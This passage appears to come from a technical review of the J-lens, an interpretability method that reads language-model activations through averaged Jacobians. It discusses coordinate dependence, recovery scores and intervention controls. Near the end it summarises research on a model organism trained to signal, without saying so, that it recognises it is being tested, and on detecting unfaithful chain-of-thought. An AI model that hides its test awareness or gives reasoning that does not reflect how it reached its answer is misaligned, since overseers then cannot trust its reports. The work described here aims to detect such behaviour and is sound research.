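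Published uses of the lens differ in how much they depend on the choice of coordinates. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* ranks tokens by the dot product of their J-lens vectors with a direction, which gives the same ranking in any coordinates. The paper also breaks the direction into a sparse combination of J-lens vectors, and that combination can change with the coordinates. *J-Comm* (2026), which uses the lens to pass information between language models, first scales every J-lens vector to length 1. With this scaling, "cat" would score highest in the example's original coordinates (3.0 against 2.8 for "dog"), but "dog" would score highest in the new ones (3.6 against 3.0 for "cat") (own calculation).

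In the coherence theory, only the magnitude depends on the choice of coordinates (own inference). The magnitude is the size of the effect of a push of length 1, and the coordinates determine which pushes have that length. Changing the coordinates can therefore change the order in which the lens ranks latents. The two coherences stay the same for any given push, because they compare effects in the final layer.

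Implementation details matter for a similar reason. The final normalisation multiplies each entry of the residual stream by its own learned factor, called a gain. *U-Space* (2026) points out that leaving out these gains changes the directions of the J-lens vectors, not only their lengths.

### Does the architecture choose the coordinates?

Murphy and Brostow argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that real transformers' architecture makes this problem less serious. Each layer normalises the residual stream vector, dividing it by its length, before reading it. The layer's weights can compensate for a change of coordinates only if the change preserves relative lengths, which limits the possible changes to rotations, reflections and a common scaling. In such an architecture, the network's function therefore fixes the angles between J-lens vectors.

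The argument rules out rewriting one trained network in arbitrary coordinates while keeping its architecture. It doesn't show that two separately trained networks will have the same angles, as Murphy and Brostow acknowledge. It also doesn't show that the architecture's angles measure similarity of meaning (own inference).

Their experiments suggest that the angles are nonetheless similar across models, though not identical. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation from one language model's J-lens vectors to another's, then steered the second model with rotated vectors for 300 words not used in the fit. In the later layers, the side effects on other words had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the second model's own vectors, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because a rotation worked about as well, relative to the best linear map,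 for an image model without the usual normalisation.

They also tried a similarity measure that doesn't depend on coordinates. For two tokens with J-lens vectors v and w, it is vᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the covariance of the two tokens' scores across the data, so it doesn't change unless the scores do (own derivation). In late layers, agreement between models was 0.91 with this measure and 0.78 with ordinary cosines, on a scale where 0 is roughly the value for unrelated models and 1 means identical patterns of similarity. Some of the disagreement between models may therefore come from how we measure angles.

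Mazaheri (2026) found in *Gathered, Not Admitted* that the lens's operations can give conflicting results even within one coordinate system. In one layer of Qwen3.6-27B, the rank correlation between a concept's rank in the readout and its coefficient in the sparse decomposition was only 0.24. The coefficient was zero in 90.9% of activations. The decomposition included one concept ranked 13,332nd in the readout and left out another ranked third. A claim that a concept is "in the J-space" should therefore specify which operation it is based on.

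### Shifts, nonlinear recodings and rescaled layers

Even the token scores change if we shift the activations. Suppose a network stores h + b instead of h, and the next layer subtracts b. The Jacobian J stays the same, but the lens now computes J(h + b) instead of Jh. With h = (1, 3) and b = (4, −2), the scores for "cat", "dog" and "fish" change from (6, 4, 2) to (2, 6, −4) (own calculation). Subtracting the average activation before applying the lens would remove the dependence on b, but the readout would then describe only how an activation differs from the average.

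A nonlinear recoding also changes the scores, because the correction to the Jacobian varies from prompt to prompt. For example (own calculation), suppose the true scores of "cat" and "dog" are h₁ and h₂, and h₁ is 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the rest. At h = (1, 0.5), the lens gives "cat" a score of 1 and "dog" 0.5. Now suppose the network stores h₁² and later takes its square root. The derivative of the "cat" score with respect to the stored number is 1/2 on the first half and 1/6 on the second, so the average is 1/3. The lens then gives "cat" 0.33 and ranks "dog" first, although the network's predictions haven't changed.

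Comparisons between layers have their own problem. Mazaheri shows that we can multiply the residual stream at each layer ℓ by any positive number a_ℓ and still have a network that computes the same function. The layers read the stream through a normalisation that ignores its length, and suitable factors on each layer's output keep the scales consistent. If L − 1 is the last layer, the averaged Jacobian becomes

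J̃_ℓ = (a_{L−1} / a_ℓ) J_ℓ

The ranked list of tokens doesn't change, because J_ℓh_ℓ is multiplied only by a_{L−1}, and the final normalisation removes that factor. But the size of J_ℓ can change arbitrarily from layer to layer. Multiplying every layer by the same number would not affect J_ℓ, so the argument works only if the factors vary with depth.

Mazaheri checked this on Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the stream from layer 20 onwards. The largest change in any token's score was 0.000014, which is rounding error. The average diagonal entry of the Jacobian doubled at layer 19 and stayed the same at layer 20, as the formula predicts. An ordinary transformer has no adjustable factor on the path that carries the stream from layer to layer, so the rescaled network has a slightly different architecture.

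Yan and colleagues report that the total squared size of the Jacobians falls with depth, but a suitable choice of a_ℓ could flatten or reverse that trend without changing any prediction (own inference). This choice doesn't affect their finding that a few position pairs dominate within each layer, because the factor is the same for every pair in a layer. For the same reason, it doesn't affect Ostrow and colleagues' rankings, as long as we compare directions within one layer.

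### The premises of the recovery theorems

The table compares the main premises of the theorems about nonlinear ICA and standard training objectives with what we know about the J-lens, to help judge whether those theorems apply to it. The comparison is our own.

| Premise | Does it hold for the J-lens? |
|---|---|
| The maps are smooth | Yes, for transformers with smooth activation functions |
| There are enough labels with varied output vectors | Usually, but the theorem covers only the last hidden layer |
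| The latent components are independent, or independent given an auxiliary variable | Unknown, and doubtful for concepts that occur together in text |
| Training makes the learned components independent | No, since predicting the next token doesn't require it |
| The components vary in enough different ways across contexts | Unknown, and the lens averages over contexts |
| The mixing function has orthogonal columns, a sparse Jacobian or a similar property | Unknown, and the lens doesn't enforce it |
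| The activation determines the latent components | Unknown for middle layers |

The theorem about labels applies only in the last layer, where J is the identity, so the J-lens is the same as the logit lens and adds nothing.

The lens differs most clearly from nonlinear ICA on the premise about variation. Methods based on an auxiliary variable rely on differences between contexts, which the J-lens averages away. In the example with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) in one context and (1, 0) and (0, 3) in the other, the two axes can be identified from the differences between contexts but not from the average.

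All these premises are sufficient for recovery but not necessary, so an unmet premise doesn't show that a readout is wrong. In the hidden Markov models, the lens found the latents without any information about what they were, and Ostrow and colleagues suggest using it this way on larger models. But its success there depended on the latents having different singular values. Each latent on a ring of eight needs two coordinates, like the sine and cosine of an angle, and both have the same singular value. The lens can therefore identify each latent's plane, but not the axes within it. If two latents had identical dynamics, all four singular values would be equal, and any rotation that mixed the two latents would give an equally valid set of directions (own inference).

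Token labels remove the ambiguity caused by equal singular values, because each token's J-lens vector comes directly from its row of the unembedding matrix. But a label describes an effect on the output and doesn't identify a separate cause. Suppose an activation holds the loudness of two speakers, s₁ and s₂, and the model can output "noisy", with a score of s₁ + s₂, or "lopsided", with a score of s₁ − s₂ (own example). The J-lens vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both labels are correct, since moving the activation along either vector makes the model more likely to output that vector's word, but neither vector corresponds to a single speaker.

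Qwen3.6-27B has 248,320 tokens but only 5,120 entries in its residual stream, so tokens and entries can't match one-to-one. Mazaheri found an average cosine similarity of 0.50 between the vectors for 20 languages, so removing the direction for one language also removes part of the others. To test whether the part specific to one language mattered, Mazaheri made its vector perpendicular to the other 19 and removed only what was left. This still weakened the effect of transplanting that language from another prompt. The result is evidence that the network uses something specific to the language, but it doesn't show that the language is an independent component of the process that produced the text.

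## Checking a readout when the true components are unknown

We don't know a language model's true components, so we can't check a readout against them. But we can still observe some failures, such as a readout that shows the same words on every prompt or predicts an effect that doesn't occur. On synthetic data, where we know the true components, we can also directly measure how well a readout recovers them.

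### The mean correlation coefficient

Researchers often score recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They compute the absolute correlation between every true component and every estimated one. They then pair each true component with a different estimate so that the sum of the paired correlations is as large as possible, and average those correlations. Several recovery scores in earlier sections are versions of the MCC.

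For example (own calculation), suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent with variance 1, and an encoder returns

y₁ = 0.96s₁ + 0.28s₂

y₂ = −0.28s₁ + 0.96s₂

The absolute correlations are:

| | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| y₂ | 0.28 | 0.96 |

Pairing y₁ with s₁ and y₂ with s₂ gives the larger total, so the MCC is 0.96. Even with an MCC this high, a derivative taken with respect to an estimated component can have the wrong sign. If a network's output is F = −0.2s₁ + s₂, then F is about 0.09y₁ + 1.02y₂ in terms of the estimates, so the derivative with respect to the first component is about 0.09 instead of −0.2.

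The MCC stays high despite this mixing because the squared correlations in each row add up to 1. A weight of 0.28 on the wrong component lowers the correlation with the right one only to √(1 − 0.28²) = 0.96.

Different patterns of mixing can also give the same average. With ten components, an MCC of 0.94 could mean that every estimate is slightly mixed, or that eight are perfect and the other two are equal mixtures of two components. If the true components are correlated, an encoder can score well even if it misses one entirely. When s₁ and s₂ have a correlation of 0.9, returning s₁ twice gives an MCC of 0.95.

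High scores can also arise by chance. If an encoder recovers two independent components up to a random rotation, the MCC is never below 0.71 and averages 0.90 (own calculation). Scores can also be low without any mixing. For example, cubing a Gaussian component loses no information but reduces its correlation with the original to 0.77. Rank correlations avoid this problem for any strictly increasing or decreasing distortion.

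It is better to publish the whole table of correlations and the score for a random rotation. If the goal is a Jacobian-based readout, we should also score the readout itself, because a method can have a high recovery score and still give an inaccurate Jacobian, as in the causal discovery experiments. A method that fails on synthetic data that meet its assumptions is unlikely to work on real data, but success on synthetic data doesn't show that real data meet those assumptions.

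### Agreement across retrained models

We can compute the MCC without the true components by comparing two trained models. If the theory determines the components up to their order and a separate distortion of each, models trained from different random seeds should have a high MCC when we compute it with rank correlations. If they don't, either the assumptions don't identify the components or training didn't reach the optimum. In both cases, we can learn little from one model's readout about the process that produced the data.

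Agreement is necessary for a claim about that process but not sufficient, because all the models may share a bias. Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for uncorrelated combinations of the recordings with the largest variance, gives a simple example (own calculation). Suppose the recordings are x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂, where the voices are independent with variance 1. With enough data, every run of PCA returns the same two outputs up to sign, so the agreement between runs is 1.00. But the first output has a correlation of 0.53 with s₁ and 0.85 with s₂, and the second has a correlation of 0.85 with s₁ and 0.53 with s₂, ignoring signs. The MCC with the true voices is therefore 0.85, and repeating the runs would not reveal the error.

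A neural network's architecture, training algorithm and penalties all bias what it learns, and changing the seed doesn't remove these biases. Varying the architecture or the training data makes the test harder to pass, but it still doesn't check assumptions that all the models share, such as the number of speakers.

A readout that is robust to one choice may also be sensitive to another. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) uses the J-lens to score how well a model's internal knowledge supports its answers. Fitting the lens on different text hardly changed the ranking of answers, with rank correlations of 0.964 to 0.990. But pooling activations over the whole question, instead of reading the last input token, reduced the correlation to between 0.161 and 0.561. These tests varied the lens settings without retraining the models, and a stable score can still be wrong.

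### Finite changes and new coordinates

The easiest way to check a derivative is to make a small change and measure its effect. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, an informal post by a self-described beginner, did this for a reimplementation of the J-lens. The largest relative error was 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ with 64-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, rounding hid the effect of small changes because GPT-2's late activations are large. This check can reveal a programming error but not what a direction means.

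A second check is whether the averaged derivative predicts the effect of a larger change. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tested this on 19 language models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. The experiment steered each model about halfway through its layers, along the J-lens vectors for 300 words, and measured how the log-probabilities of 1,500 candidate words changed. In 18 of the models, steering made the target word the top candidate for 92% to 100% of the 300 words. In the remaining model, Qwen3-8B, the figure was only 52% at that depth but 98.7% at a later layer.

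The predicted and measured changes for the other words had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 when the words were shuffled. The averaged derivative therefore roughly predicts the order of large changes, but the correlation doesn't test their size. Like the swaps described earlier, this result doesn't show that the models normally use these directions.

We can also test whether a conclusion depends on the choice of coordinates. We rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates, as in the earlier examples, confirm that the predictions haven't changed, and repeat the analysis. If the conclusion changes, it depends on the coordinates as well as on the function the network computes. If it stays the same, it could still be wrong, since a badly chosen word list is equally bad in any coordinates.

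### Random and shuffled controls

An edit's success rate means little without a random edit's success rate for comparison. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), which doesn't use the J-lens, a hand-built edit to Qwen2.5-3B produced the intended answer in 58.3% of held-out cases. An edit along a random direction had the same success rate, so the result doesn't show that the hand-built direction itself had an effect. A direction learned by optimisation did control the answer.

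Shuffling the prompts can show whether a readout depends on its input at all. A readout can score well by showing common tokens regardless of what the activation contains, because those tokens are often the right prediction. In the GPT-2 post, deleting all but the largest 1% of the J-lens matrix's entries seemed to improve the lens, which then beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, its top token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces.

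Random directions are a weak baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any particular direction (own calculation). Outperforming random directions shows that the chosen direction matters, but to show that the J-lens was needed to find it, we have to compare the J-lens with a simpler method, such as the logit lens.

### Intervening on the direction that the lens reads

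A good intervention test predicts a specific result. A probe is a simple model trained to read a variable from activations. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a probe "intervention-faithful" to the extent that changing the variable along the probe's direction changes the output as the true relationship predicts. A probe can read a variable accurately while relying heavily on what the paper calls "dead weight", a direction with almost no effect on the output.

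Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared J-lens directions with several alternatives. They gave Minerva-7B, an Italian and English language model, prompts that contained a falsehood, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" In 25 cases, the model accepted the falsehood although the correct name was among the J-lens's top ten tokens in the later layers. They then removed different directions from the activations in those layers and generated new answers:

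| Direction removed | Answers corrected, out of 25 | Answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vector for the false name | 11 | 22 |
| Random vector | 0 | 7 |
| J-lens vector for an unrelated token | 0 | 3 |
| J-lens vector for the true name | 0 | 12 |
| Direction of a probe for falsehood | 0 | 3 |

Two people judged the answers for the first two rows without knowing which direction had been removed, and an automatic check covered the others. Removing the false name also made three answers worse.

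The controls suggest that the effect is specific to the false name, but the random control was probably too mild. Removing a direction subtracts only the part of the activation that lies along it. For a random direction, that part averages 1/4,096 of the activation's squared length (own calculation), and rescaling the random vector doesn't change this. A stricter control would use directions along which the activations are as large as they are along the tested direction.

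The logit lens came closer to matching the J-lens. On the automatic check, removing its direction for the false name restored the correct answer in 12 cases, compared with 13 for the J-lens. The experiment therefore supports using directions for particular tokens, but it doesn't show that the J-lens is better than the logit lens at finding them. The J-lens showed the correct name in 25 of 29 wrong answers, compared with 21 for the logit lens, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.125).

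The correct name appearing in a readout also doesn't prove that the model had computed the answer. For a question about the Mona Lisa, the J-lens showed several painters' names in an early layer, so the correct one might have been just one of many candidates (own inference). Counting how often equally plausible wrong names reach the top ten would test this.

The probe distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy at layer 10, but removing its direction did not correct any answers. This shows that we can read information from a direction without being able to use that direction to control the answer. However, the direction was removed in layers 19 to 29, where the probe was only about 61% accurate, so the model might still use the information in earlier layers (own inference).

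A failed intervention doesn't prove that a concept is absent, because the best direction depends on the type of edit. *MicroLens* (2026) tried to make Gemma-3-4B name a different capital city by adding a direction at the last token. The logit-lens direction worked for 90% of items from layer 7 onwards, but the J-lens direction worked only from layer 28. *MicroLens* still recommends the J-lens for swapping one fact for another earlier in the prompt. In the layers where it compared these swaps, the logit lens succeeded in 2% and 16% of cases, and random edits of the same size succeeded in at most 1%.

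### Independent tests of the lens as a detector

The GPT-2 post also compared how well the J-lens and the logit lens predict tokens. The J-lens was worse at predicting the next token at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that the J-lens predicts the next token poorly, so the more relevant result is that it was also worse at predicting the five tokens after that, at the one layer tested in GPT-2 small. However, these models are small and old, the logit lens works unusually well on them, and neither test measures how well the lenses detect intermediate concepts.

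A stricter test needs a model whose hidden state we can label. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add § to its answer when it recognises that it is being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations using methods built on the original model, including the J-lens, linear probes and an activation oracle (a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations).

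The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) for each method at its best position, just before the model starts to reason. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the symbol gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Prompts | J-lens, original word list | J-lens, extended word list | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
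| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The J-lens score depends on how much probability the lens gives to words about evaluation. With Anthropic's word list, the lens performed close to chance, but with an extended list it had the highest median of any method. The lens and the activations were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the choice of words and the method of combining them.

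The 0.717 probably overstates how well the lens would do on new data. It comes from the best of 22 ways of scoring the lens, all compared on the same cases, and that method also subtracts a score for words about ordinary use (own inference). Repeating the whole selection with shuffled labels would show how high the best of 22 scores can get by chance.

Every BBH prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and a baseline using only that word predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, higher than that of any method in the table. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable.

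The symbol is also an imperfect label. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model described as test questions, but not on those where that model suspected someone was testing its behaviour. A lens that detected this suspicion would therefore seem wrong when checked against the symbol (own inference). Donnelly and colleagues studied only one trained model, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that interpretability results on such models depend strongly on how researchers train them.

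Word lists also need to suit the model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 15 English and 35 Chinese terms to detect signs of falsehood in Qwen3-8B, because the lens shows words in both languages and an English-only list would have missed many of them.

Another approach is to learn the words from labelled examples. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* to detect when a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. They compared faithful and unfaithful reasoning on the same questions and found the J-lens vectors that best matched the difference at each layer and stage of the reasoning. They then trained a classifier on how strongly new examples matched those vectors.

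Across five datasets, the classifier's average balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, was 0.749 on Qwen3 and 0.737 on Llama 3.1, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best baselines. On Qwen3, the best baseline didn't learn from labels, and the baseline probes trained on labels read only one token. Some of the advantage may come from using labels and covering more of the reasoning rather than from the J-lens itself (own inference). Training the same classifier on random directions, with the same layers and stages, would separate these explanations.

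*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions to detect wrong answers. The researchers found the token that most often ranked first in the J-lens readout over the last ten layers, then pushed the activations along its vector in both directions until the answer changed. The size of the smallest push that changes the answer is called the answer's "causal robustness margin". In all 15 combinations of three models and five datasets, correct answers had larger margins on average than wrong ones. The AUC for detecting wrong answers ranged from 0.56 to 0.75.

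The margin added information to agreement between repeated answers, a common measure of uncertainty, in every combination. On medical questions, however, adding it to a measure based on the model's token probabilities worsened detection in all three models. The main experiments used only J-lens directions, so the margins may reflect how easily any push of the same size would change the answer (own inference).

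Komanduri and colleagues then trained the models on new facts. Llama's average margin rose by 0.018 for questions about people and things covered in training and fell by 0.006 for others. Qwen's average margin rose by 0.018 for the first group and 0.016 for the second, although its accuracy on the second group barely changed. Most of Qwen's increase therefore seems to be a general effect of training rather than a result of learning particular facts (own inference).

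### An order of work

Suppose the J-lens shows words such as "test" and "exam" on some prompts, and we want to claim that the model recognises when someone is testing it. The following order puts cheap tests that could refute the claim before expensive ones:

1. Replace the Jacobian with the identity matrix and confirm that the result matches the logit lens. Then compare a few derivatives with small finite changes. If either check fails, fix the code first.
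2. Run the lens on unrelated prompts. If "test" and "exam" appear just as often, they tell us nothing about these prompts in particular.
3. Fix the word list and the scoring rule before looking at new prompts. Compare the lens with the logit lens and with a baseline that sees only the text. If the baseline does as well, the lens adds nothing to detection.
4. If the claim uses angles, sparse decompositions or the sizes of gradients, repeat the analysis in new coordinates. Drop any conclusion that changes, or state which coordinates it depends on.
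5. Predict how the model's behaviour should change if it stops recognising tests, beyond no longer writing the word "test". Then remove the direction, and compare the result with removing the logit-lens direction and random directions that change the activations by the same amount.
6. If the claim is about hidden causes in the data, run the whole method on synthetic data with known causes, including some that break its assumptions.
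7. Retrain the model with different seeds, data and architectures. This is by far the most expensive step for a language model, and we need it only if the claim extends beyond the network we already have.
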